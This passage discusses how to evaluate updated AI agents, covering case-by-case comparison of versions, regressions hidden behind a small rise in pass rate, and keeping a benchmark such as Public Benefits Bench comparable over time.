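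The old and new versions of an agent should also be compared case by case. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 500 cases, and the new one fixes 25 of them but fails 20 that the old one passed. The pass rate rises from 90 to 91 percent, which looks like a small improvement. But if most of the 20 new failures involve people with a single name, the update has made the agent considerably worse for Sari.

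The test should change slowly. Keeping some cases the same makes versions comparable, and adding new, unpublished cases guards against models that were trained on the old ones. If testers replace the simulated user or the judge, they should rerun the old agent with the replacement. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the agent improved or the test got easier. Vals AI no longer runs the first version of Public Benefits Bench on new models, so that version's scores can't serve as a baseline for them.
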